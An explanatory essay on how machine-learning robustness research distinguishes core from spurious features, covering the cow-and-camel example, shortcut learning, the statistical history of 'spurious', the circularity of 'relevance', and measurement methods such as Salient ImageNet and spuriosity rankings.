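# Core and spurious features: what the distinction means and how robustness research draws it

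## What core and spurious features are, and where the terms come from

In machine learning, a *core feature* is a property of an input that is part of what the input's label means. A *spurious feature* also predicts the label in the training data, but it merely accompanies the thing the label names. The usual example is a program that must tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. People mostly photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so the program can score well by checking the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Nearly everyone would agree that the cow's shape is core and the pasture is spurious. It is much less clear what procedure leads to that answer, or whether the same procedure would work on a harder case.

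### How a classifier comes to rely on pasture

The program in the story is a *classifier*, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The correct category for a photograph is its *label*, and the photographs and their labels make up the *training data*. A *feature* is any property of an input that a model could use for its prediction, such as a patch of green pixels or the outline of a hump in a photograph, or a word or topic in a text. The model receives only the pixels and labels, and has to find the features itself.

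Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. Given n photographs x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, it searches for the model f with the smallest average loss,

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula has no term for how f reaches its answers. Suppose the data hold 1,000 cows, 900 of them on grass, and 1,000 camels, 900 of them on sand, with the remaining animals on each other's ground. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is right 1,800 times out of 2,000. On fresh photographs from the same sources it will again be right about 90% of the time, and on cows at the beach it will never be right. A difference like this between the training data and the data that a model meets later is a *distribution shift*.

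With a perfect search and unlimited data, ERM would not stop at 90%, because a rule based on the animal itself would be right every time. In practice, that rule can be harder to reach. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) contains a simplified cow and camel problem in which the animal's coordinates fully determine the label but are on a scale a hundred times smaller than the background's. A linear model needs large weights to reach zero error from the animal alone, so training may first find a solution that relies on the background.

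Sometimes several rules fit the training data equally well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star was in the top right or bottom left, and the moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned to use location. Shape would have worked equally well on the training images, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules would have fit any number of additional images of the same kind.

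The paper uses this example to build a nested classification of decision rules. Some possible rules fit the training data. Some of those also pass a standard test on new examples from the same distribution, and only some of the rules that pass still succeed when conditions change. A *shortcut* is a rule that passes the standard test by using spurious features but fails when conditions change.

The cow and camel story is a thought experiment, although it is often mistaken for a report of a real one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it and cited *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The first figure of the 2018 paper shows three photographs of cows with the labels that a commercial recognition service returned. The service labeled the cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top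 five labels for either of the two photographs taken by the sea.

Beery and colleagues took their measurements on images from wildlife cameras at fixed sites in the American Southwest. A network that had learned 15 animal classes at ten sites misclassified 19.06% of new images from those sites and 41.04% of images from nine sites it had never seen. When the researchers cropped the photographs to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping therefore halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, which fits the idea that surroundings matter, though it also removes the need to find the animal in the image. A little over two years later, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) described the work of Beery and colleagues as a network trained on camels and cows. That story is a good illustration, but it is separate from the camera study, which is decent evidence for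 the general phenomenon.

### What statisticians meant by "spurious"

The word "spurious" came into machine learning from statistics. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Karl Pearson and Udny Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the following century. Both men also studied misleading correlations. In a passage reproduced on the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*, Pearson noted that two quantities can be unrelated within each of several groups and still correlate when the groups are combined. He proposed calling such a correlation spurious.

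In the sense that became standard, a correlation is spurious when neither variable acts on the other. Such a correlation can arise by chance or from a common cause. Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations Between Time-Series?*, attributed some of the odd correlations between quantities that change over time to chance, and expected them to fade if observed for much longer. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give an example of a common cause. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two rise and fall together, but a barrage that altered the tide would not change the brightness of the night.

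This is *confounding*, in which a common cause makes two variables correlate though neither causes the other. We can check for it by holding the suspected cause fixed. Among nights with the same phase of the moon, the tide should no longer help predict the light. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, traces this idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and notes that Herbert Simon argued in 1954 that the problem needs a precise, usable definition of causality. Without one, we can't tell which third variables to hold fixed, or what it means if the correlation remains.

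Bell and Wang point out that, in the moon example, someone could predict the tide fairly well by measuring the light at night. The correlation is spurious by the statistician's definition, but it is also stable, because the moon will keep affecting both the light and the tide. Calling the correlation spurious means only that it doesn't support a causal conclusion, so the light can still be used for prediction.

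Machine-learning researchers define "spurious" differently. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, applies the word to any correlation between the target and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. That definition depends on what someone intends rather than on causation. The change is practical, because a model learns from a fixed dataset, where nobody can change one variable to see its effect on another. Bell and Wang found a causal framing in only 12 of the 287 papers they examined, and they describe calling a correlation spurious as a judgement about which correlations a developer wants.

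The older and newer senses overlap, but neither contains the other. A statistician would call the link between night-time light and the tide spurious, but an engineer may be happy to use the light to predict the tide. The pasture is arguably the reverse case. Farmers put cows on grass because they are cows, so the animal influences the background, and the link between them is not spurious in the old sense (even if photographers exaggerate it), but it is still unwanted. In the worked example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the variable that the method should learn to ignore is likewise an *effect* of the variable it has to predict.

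### Predicting, using, and ought not to use

When someone says that a network "relies on a spurious feature", they are usually making three claims. In the standard example of cow photographs, the claims are that pasture predicts the label "cow" in the photographs, that the network uses pasture, and that it ought not to. People tend to treat these as one claim because all three are true in that example, but they need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

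Counting the training images shows that pasture predicts the label, since 900 of the 1,000 cows stand on grass, but it doesn't show whether a particular network uses pasture. A network that relies on the animal's outline will still output "cow" if an editor pastes the cow onto sand. The stars and moons are a clearer example. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, would have prevented it from using location as a shortcut. Location would still have predicted the label just as well, because the training images would have been the same. Finding out whether a model uses a feature requires experimenting on the model, for instance by changing the background and watching the output.

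If the experiment shows that the network changes its answer with the ground, whether that is a fault depends on what the network is for. A land agency might want to find grazing land in a photo archive but have only animal tags to train on. For that agency, a network that answers "cow" whenever a photo shows pasture is working correctly, and one that picks out a cow on a beach is making a mistake. The photographs and the network's behaviour are the same as before, and only the purpose has changed. A person can also hold that a cow classifier should ignore the ground even when the data contain every animal on every ground in equal numbers, so that pasture does not help predict the animal.

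Some published definitions blur these distinctions. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, although the attributes they study predict it very well in training. Presumably they mean that the attribute would not predict the label in general. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects to the same wording in an earlier survey because a spurious correlation can be perfect. This objection seems right. If all 1,000 cows stood on grass and all 1,000 camels on sand, grass would predict the label without error but would still not be part of what "cow" means.

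### Neighbouring terms

Several other words circulate for the same group of problems, and they are not quite interchangeable.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the term *shortcut* only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, which a dataset can contain even if no model exploits it. Geirhos and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction when they refer to "shortcut opportunities" in the data, though they also use "shortcut feature" for the property itself.

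People use the term *dataset bias* when they attribute the problem to how the data was collected, such as photographers taking their pictures of cows in pastures. The phrase suggests that better collection would fix the problem, which is only partly true, because cows do spend their time on grass and a larger sample would still show them there. *Artifact* is a narrower term for a trace of how people made the data, such as a photographer's tag in the corner of a picture, or the metal token that radiology technicians place on a patient, in the corner of the image field, when they take an X-ray. A model for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise hospitals partly from such tokens, and the hospital predicted the disease because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

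Beery and colleagues list six *nuisance* factors in camera images, including blur, poor light and bushes in front of the animal. These make recognition harder but need not predict anything; blur can hide a cow and a camel equally well. *Confounder* strictly means the common cause (the moon, in the example above), but many machine-learning papers use it loosely for the misleading feature.

The term *Clever Hans cue* comes from animal psychology. Hans was a horse who drew crowds in Germany in the early twentieth century because he seemed to do arithmetic. Careful examination showed that he was responding to slight, involuntary cues in the faces and posture of the people around him, and he could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. The comparison emphasizes how this kind of success misleads observers, since more correct answers would only have made Hans's audience more confident.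 His reliance on cues became visible only when the conditions changed, just as the classifier's does when it is shown a cow on a beach.

### The water behind the waterbird

The cow is an easy case because nobody thinks that grass has anything to do with the meaning of "cow". Water is a harder case in Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a model sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Researchers usually treat the water as spurious, because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. But waterbirds do live on and around water, which is how the category got its name, so the correlation is not an accident of photography.

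In *Navigating Shortcuts*, which feature counts as spurious can depend on the task. If the person who sets the task wants birds sorted by habitat, the water becomes the relevant feature, and the correlation between the bird's appearance and the label becomes spurious. That leaves the question of what, other than someone's choice, could determine which feature is core. Each of the following sections gives an answer for the water, and the answers are not all the same.

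## Why relevance is hard to define without circularity

A natural definition of a spurious feature is one that predicts the label but is irrelevant to the task. To apply it to the water behind the waterbird, we need to know what makes a feature relevant. Taken together, researchers' explanations of relevance depend on the idea of a core feature, which is what we were trying to define.

### Going round the circle

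Many definitions rely on the word "relevant" or a close synonym. Izmailov and colleagues (2022), whom Bell and Wang quote, describe spurious features as patterns that correlate with the target in training but are "not inherently relevant to the learning problem". Jiang and colleagues call them "non-essential features" and give background, texture and secondary objects as examples. These definitions make sense to a reader who already knows that the bird is essential, but they don't help someone who is unsure about the water.

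Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, are more specific. Their spurious patterns are predictive in training but "irrelevant to the true labeling function". A labelling function is a rule f that gives the correct label for every possible input, and a natural reading of "irrelevant" is that f ignores the feature. If f(b, g) is the correct label for a photograph with bird b and background g, then the background is irrelevant when

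f(b, g) = f(b, g′) for every bird b and every pair of backgrounds g and g′.

This definition works as long as we know f. The water in a photograph is irrelevant if f sorts photographs by the bird they show, but it is the only relevant feature if f sorts them by habitat.

The training data may not be enough to determine f, even though they contain the correct labels for several thousand inputs. If every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, labeling by the bird and labeling by the background fit equally well, so either could be the true function. The same was true of shape and location for the stars and moons.

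Relevance then depends on what the researcher intends. Bell and Wang describe developers as working with a loose, abstract idea of the function they want, which they cannot write down precisely. If asked, they would presumably say that the model should rely on the bird and not its surroundings, which means it should use the core features. Some descriptions mention the intention directly. Kirichenko and colleagues associate core features with "the desired attributes of the data", and Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, describe spurious features as "undesired auxiliary features". The definition is therefore circular. A feature is spurious if it is irrelevant, and irrelevant if the true function ignores it, but the true function is the one that uses the core features, which are the predictive features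 that are not spurious.

None of these papers states the full circle of definitions. Most stop after a step or two, which does no harm for cows and pasture because everyone classifies them the same way. But when two people disagree about a feature, as they might about the water, neither can use the definition to show that the other is wrong.

### What the training data leave open

An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues comes close to isolating the step about the data. The images in Waterbirds are cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of places, and the bird matches its background in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. The researchers discarded the mismatched images, so every remaining waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They then trained one network to tell the birds apart and another to tell the backgrounds apart. In the second task, which they call the inverted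 problem, the bird is the spurious feature. Going by the paper's description, the two training sets seem to contain the same images sorted into the same two classes, so the tasks would differ only in what the researchers say the classes are.

Both networks did badly on test images that mixed birds and backgrounds. The bird network got 38.4% right in its worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background it handled worst, and the background network got 36.1% right in its own worst group. The bird network's worst-group accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, and the background network's rose to 92.7% when they removed the bird. If the training sets really were the same, one network could have served for both tasks, and its answer for a duck in a forest would be right for one task and wrong for the other.

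This is a special case of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source. In one experiment, they trained the language model BERT from scratch five times with different random seeds, then trained each of the five versions 20 separate times to score how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models did about equally well, with scores that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90.

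The researchers then tested for a gender stereotype by comparing how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. For each model, they correlated the difference between the two scores with the real percentage of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and had little relation to performance on the main task (the rank correlation was 0.21, with a confidence interval that reached zero). All the models had the same data and training recipe, so these can't have determined how far a model would rely on gender. That conclusion doesn't depend on which models were tested, although these models are old and the size of the spread is weak evidence about current systems.

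The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in the 1950s as his "new riddle of induction". Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. Examining more emeralds today doesn't help decide between them. Goodman's answer was that people have a longer history of making predictions with "green", which is a fact about people rather than emeralds. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning, writing that data cannot replace assumptions.

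A preference for simpler rules, which might exclude "grue" as contrived, often selects the shortcut in image classification. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on the digit, which is easier to recognise, and their worst-group accuracy was 0% once the halves no longer matched. The researchers had decided in advance that the digit was spurious and the vehicle was core. They could have made the opposite choice with the same training images, and the networks would then have learned the core feature.

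Not every dataset is neutral in this way. In the ordinary version of Waterbirds, a rule based on the bird fits the 240 mismatched images, while a rule based on the background gets them wrong. One could therefore define the true function, without circularity, as whichever rule fits all the labels. But the bird rule fits only because the people who built the dataset labelled a duck in a forest as a waterbird. In the inverted problem, the background rule fits the same images instead. The labels therefore reflect someone's earlier decision about what the task is.

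The rule that best fits the labels is sometimes one that nobody wants. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor who made such a mark may have known something the photograph does not show, so the most accurate possible rule for those photographs has to use the ink. But the ink will be missing when a doctor consults the classifier before making a diagnosis. If a feature helps fit the labels, that is some evidence that it is core, but it can't be the definition of a core feature.

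### Four objections to a metal token

If the data don't settle the matter, researchers must be using some other criterion, and Bell and Wang tried to find out what it is. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and collected 713 papers that had an open PDF and at least one citation. From a random sample of 200, they kept 49 relevant papers and added 16 that they found through bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then agreed on a set of categories. With an assistant, they applied the categories to the other 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287.

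They found four main reasons for calling a correlation spurious, which they call *pragmatic frames*:

- Generalisability (126 papers): the correlation does not hold in new data.
- Relevance (104 papers): the correlation has nothing to do with the task.
- Harmfulness (80 papers): using the correlation hurts people or treats them unfairly.
- Human-likeness (53 papers): a person doing the same task would not use the correlation.

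The 12 papers with a causal definition are a small minority. A paper could fall under more than one heading, so the counts add up to more than 287. The counts are also fairly rough. The search terms would miss papers that discuss the same problem only as "dataset bias" or "group robustness". Many researchers also never define spuriousness exactly, so Bell and Wang often had to classify papers by the reasons given for caring about it. A paper that mentions fairness in its introduction may use a quite different test in its experiments.

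The frames are easier to tell apart in a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and held out X-rays from an Indiana hospital network for testing. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from the other two sources.

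The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on the images from Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. Much of the network's performance on those images could therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

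To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana AUCs are imprecise, but we would expect this pattern if the network was using the hospital as a cue.

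The metal token comes from a different part of the study, in which the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It did this almost perfectly for NIH and Mount Sinai, and a heatmap showed that it had picked up on the token in the corner of the image. Bell and Wang describe this as a finding about the pneumonia detector, but the heatmap does not show that the detector used the token. The token may not have been necessary, since in a sample of NIH X-rays, most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

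Suppose a detector does use the token. Bell and Wang suggest that we could object to this under any of the four frames, and the objections are quite different.

Under the relevance frame, the objection to the token is that it is not part of the patient's lungs. This is convincing if the task is to describe the lungs, but the hospital is relevant to estimating the probability that the patient has pneumonia, because the pneumonia label was nearly thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. Doctors also use context when they diagnose pneumonia, which Zech and colleagues note depends on the patient's history and symptoms as well as the X-ray.

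The drop in Indiana is evidence against the token, but testing for generalisability would not expose a misleading cue that is the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network could learn to detect collapsed lungs by looking for the tube, and this might work across many hospitals. It would still miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

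The human-likeness objection is that no radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a piece of metal. As a general principle, this objection assumes that radiologists already look at the right things. But Bell and Wang point out that developers of medical AI often want to outperform doctors. If a network discovered a real sign of pneumonia that no radiologist knows about, the human-likeness frame would count that sign as spurious.

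Finally, the detector could harm someone, for instance by clearing a sick patient because the token came from a hospital where pneumonia is rare. How serious this is depends on how the hospital uses the output. The patient may die if nobody looks at the X-rays that the network clears, but may only wait a few extra hours if the score just determines which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

The choice of frame also affects what counts as a fix. Cropping the token out of the image would satisfy someone who objected only to the token's irrelevance, but it would probably do little for performance in Indiana, because the model can still identify the hospital from the rest of the image.

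### The angler and the tench

Bell and Wang argue that relevance comes from how researchers interpret the task, not from properties of the data. Their example is a photograph from ImageNet, a dataset in which each image has one label from a list of 1,000. The photograph is labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, and shows a person posing with a tench they have caught. Kirichenko and colleagues note that most images with this label show a fisherman holding the fish. The list includes "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so in ImageNet the fish is relevant and the angler is a spurious feature, even though the angler was probably the photographer's main subject.

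The example shows that the photograph alone can't determine what is relevant, but it doesn't show that researchers are free to decide. The researcher chooses the label, but the label's meaning, which doesn't depend on the researcher, then largely determines which features are relevant. If the label is "tench", the fish's fins are relevant and the angler's hands are not, because "tench" refers to a kind of fish. If the label were "fishing trophy", the hands would matter.

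### Whether a stated purpose is enough

This suggests a reply to the whole circularity argument. Relevance can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. Footpaths belong on a map for hikers but not on one for pilots, and that doesn't make the choice a matter of taste. On this view, the circularity arises only because researchers don't fully state the task. Once they do, there is a definite answer to whether the water is relevant.

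D'Amour and colleagues offer some support for this. They point out that, by definition, people can resolve underspecification by adding criteria for choosing among equally accurate models. In one of their case studies, models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records relied to varying degrees on the time of day, which matters partly because wards tend to order blood tests on a schedule. In a preliminary test, a model that never saw the time stamps was just as accurate on ordinary test data. Someone who decides that ward routine is irrelevant can therefore impose that decision, in this case without losing accuracy.

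The reply seems mostly right, but a full statement of the task is longer than one might expect. The instruction "Sort these photographs into waterbirds and landbirds" is probably enough for a clear photograph of a duck, where the water is irrelevant. But if fog hides everything except a dark shape on a lake, a birdwatcher would take the lake into account and would be right more often as a result. Whether a model should do the same depends on where its photographs will come from and whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer, and the instruction doesn't specify either.

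It may be impossible to state a task completely. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, so people need machine learning to estimate it from examples. Someone who could write down a rule that labels every photograph correctly would not need to train a classifier.

We don't need the complete function to decide whether one feature is core or spurious. The requirement "the answer must stay the same when only the background changes" makes the water spurious, even though it doesn't explain how to recognise a duck. A partial requirement like this is enough, provided that it doesn't just tell the model to use the core features. The purpose of the task can therefore keep the distinction from being arbitrary, but only by adding information that is in neither the training inputs nor the word "relevant".

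### Information from outside the circle

Researchers can get this information from several sources. Each avoids the circularity because a person can consult it without already knowing which features are core, but each still requires some human judgment.

| Source | What it can tell us about the water | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the class | Whether water is part of what "waterbird" means | Whose definition to use, and whether an animal's habitat is part of it |
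| Intervention | Whether the correct label changes when we swap only the background | Which swaps leave the meaning of the photograph alone |
| Other environments | Whether water still predicts waterbirds at other sites | Which sites to compare |
| Named groups | Whether a model fails on waterbirds that are on land | Which attributes to use when dividing up the data |
| Human behaviour | Whether people rely on the water | Which people to ask, and whether the model should copy them |
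| Harm | Whether relying on the water hurts anyone | Which harms count, and how much |

To define the class, a researcher can ask people which parts of a picture belong to the object, as the Salient ImageNet project did, but someone has to write the question. A researcher can also use an intervention to require *counterfactual invariance*, which means that a model's prediction must not change when we change a named attribute and hold fixed everything that attribute does not cause, but the researcher has to name the attribute first.

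Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation counted as spurious whenever it failed in some environment, every correlation would be spurious, since we can always imagine data in which it fails. For example, a bird's webbed feet would not predict "waterbird" in a dataset where someone had assigned the labels at random. Researchers often ask instead for correlations that survive "natural" or "real-world" changes, but they rarely specify which changes those are. The choice matters because a classifier may work on photographs from another city but fail on photographs from another continent.

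Defining groups requires a similar choice. Kirichenko and colleagues write that the background in Waterbirds "becomes a spurious feature" because the groups are so unequal in size. But those groups exist only because someone chose to divide the photographs by background as well as by bird. Dividing them by the bird's size or the time of day instead would have produced other groups, perhaps just as unequal, and a different candidate for the spurious feature.

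We can measure human behaviour, but the measurements vary. Bell and Wang cite evidence that some well-known findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the experiments in other societies. Most of the original participants came from rich, Western countries. A standard based on "what people use" may therefore reflect what a particular group of students uses.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about harm. Bell and Wang give the example of an image generator that draws nurses as women and chief executives as men. Most nurses are women, and most chief executives of large American companies are men, so the generator has learned correlations that hold outside its training data. People who object to its pictures usually know this. They disagree with the developer about whether the pictures should show these jobs as they are now or as they could be,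 and more data on who holds the jobs would not resolve that disagreement.

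## Asking people what belongs to the object

One way to decide whether a feature is core is to ask people whether it is part of the object the label names. A duck's beak is part of the duck and the lake is not, so the beak is core and the lake is spurious. Singla and Feizi (2021) turned this idea into a procedure in *Salient ImageNet*. They define core features as those that are "always a part of the object definition", and spurious features as those that tend to appear with the object without being part of it. Choosing which features to ask about was the hard part, because nobody can look through a million photographs and list every feature a network might use.

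### From neurons to a vote

Singla and Feizi drew up the list using a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. It had been adversarially trained to keep its predictions stable under small hostile changes to the pixels. Neurons in such networks often respond to things people can recognise, such as a patch of ground. The researchers looked at the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer. To score a class, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight for that class and adds up the results.

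Because the score is a sum, we can work out how much each neuron contributes to it. The importance of neuron j for class i is

importance(i, j) = r̄ⱼ(i) · wᵢⱼ,

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the neuron's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the neuron to the class. The researchers kept the five most important neurons for each class. An earlier method had picked neurons whose activity was informative about the network's mistakes, but that would miss a spurious feature that helps the network get every image right.

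They then asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whether the region that activated each neuron was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. For each neuron, workers saw the five images that activated it most, a heatmap marking the responsible region of each image, and a copy of each image altered to activate the neuron more strongly. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it. Workers also saw the name and definition of the class and three sample photographs. Five workers judged each neuron, and it counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background".

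The survey covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mostly ones on which networks did especially well or badly. With five neurons listed for each class, workers judged 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron. They labeled 160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such pair. Spurious features were more common among the fourth and fifth neurons on each list, so workers would probably have found more if the lists had been longer.

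Five images per feature are too few to test a model on, so Singla and Feizi extended each verdict to the 65 training images of the class that activated the neuron most. They assumed the heatmaps would mark the same thing in all 65. To check this, they showed workers the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked images for each spurious feature. A majority saw the same thing in both sets for 152 of the 160 features, or 95%. This is good evidence that the heatmaps are consistent, but it doesn't show that the original verdicts were right. The check also left out the 1,000 core features.

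### Adding noise through a mask

Each heatmap also serves as a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The researchers corrupt an image x by replacing it with

x + σ (z ⊙ m),

where z is random noise, σ sets its strength and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so that the noise falls mainly on the highlighted region. *Core accuracy* is a model's accuracy when the noise covers the spurious regions, and *spurious accuracy* is its accuracy when the noise covers the core regions. A model that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. Singla and Feizi chose noise over blacking out the region because ordinary networks have never trained on pictures with black patches, and might fail on them just because they look strange.

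Their most striking case was "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Noise over any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over any one core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Regions of different sizes receive different amounts of noise, but Singla and Feizi report similar trends after making the amounts comparable. They also compared four standard models across many classes, and all four lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. They concluded that the models don't distinguish between the two.

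That conclusion now looks too strong. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the survey to all 1,000 classes, and workers judged 630 of 5,000 features spurious. The paper also identified several problems with the original measurements. Core accuracy and spurious accuracy were measured on different sets of images. The masks could also overlap, so noise meant for the background might land on the animal, and some of the drop for "drake" could have come from noise on the duck itself.

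In the revised test, both measures use the same images. The researchers widen the core mask slightly and treat everything outside it as non-core. They also introduce a score, *relative core sensitivity*, to allow for the fact that some models tolerate noise better than others:

(core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where ā is the average of the two accuracies and the denominator is the largest gap that is possible with that average. A model with a core accuracy of 60% and a spurious accuracy of 20% has an average of 40%, so the gap could have been at most 80 points, and the model scores 0.5. Across 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. The four models in the original comparison were all convolutional, so they probably do favour the object over its surroundings, if less than one might want.

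### Otters on land

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, keep the workers' verdicts but object to the noise. Real photographs don't have noise in just one region, the results change with its strength, and some models have practised on noisy images. Wang and colleagues compare ordinary photographs instead. They define the *spuriosity* of an image x for class c as

(1/|S(c)|) · Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

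where the sum runs over S(c), the neurons that workers judged spurious for that class, rᵢ(x) is a neuron's activation on the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation over the class. An image with high spuriosity therefore activates those neurons more than is usual for its class. For "otter", the top images show otters in water and the bottom ones show otters on land.

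The *spurious gap* is a model's accuracy on a class's ten highest-spuriosity validation images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. All 89 tested models did worse on the low-spuriosity images, by roughly 10 to 30 points. The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues infer that the training data matter far more than the training method. The method probably still matters somewhat. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which looks at the image patches that a transformer relies on most, reports that training significantly affects how far models rely on core features.

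The noise test and the photograph test give conflicting results for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In the noise test, CLIP transformers without any ImageNet training had the lowest relative core sensitivity of all. In the photograph test, CLIP models without ImageNet training did better on low-spuriosity images than their accuracy on high-spuriosity images would predict. Both tests used judgments from the same survey, so the conflict comes from how they measure a model's reliance on a feature. The photograph test seems the better guide to ordinary use, although a photograph of an otter on land may differ from one of an otter in water in many ways besides the water.

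For 15.7% of the classes, models did *worse* when the spurious feature was prominent. Their accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower on average when the photograph showed a lot of the car's body. A car body is spurious for "car wheel" but core for ImageNet's car classes, so a model can reasonably label a photograph of a whole car as one of those. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the high-spuriosity images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity images. Many of these "mistakes" may be reasonable answers that don't match the image's single label, as with the angler and the tench.

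### Taking the object away

Another approach is to remove the object and see whether the model still predicts its class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that masking only the object leaves its outline visible, and covering it with a box may hide much of the picture. *Corner Cases* (2025) avoids the outline by inpainting, which uses software to fill the gap with plausible background. A ConvNeXt network still recognised classes such as "canoe", "gondola" and "snorkel" fairly often from the inpainted images. The paper treats classes with low accuracy after inpainting, such as "Chihuahua", as ones where the model relies heavily on core features. Low accuracy doesn't quite show this, because a background can influence a model's answer without being enough to produce it.

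Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that show the spurious feature without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough on its own to make a model predict the class. Their test set has 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. At least two of four classifiers had already made the expected mistake on each photograph, so the set shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

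### Training on the verdicts

Once people have marked the core regions, researchers can train a model to rely on them. The objective that Singla and colleagues call *Core Risk Minimization* is

minimise the average of ℓ(f(x + z ⊙ (1 − c)), y),

where c is the core mask and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. It is ordinary training with noise on everything outside the core region. If nobody has marked an image, the researchers set c to 1 everywhere, the noise disappears and the formula becomes ERM again.

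Training with noise on every batch made the model worse on clean images, so the researchers left the noise out of a random half of the batches. They also added a penalty for predictions that are sensitive to pixels outside the core. With both changes, a ResNet-50's core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and its accuracy on clean images from 74.4% to 75.0%.

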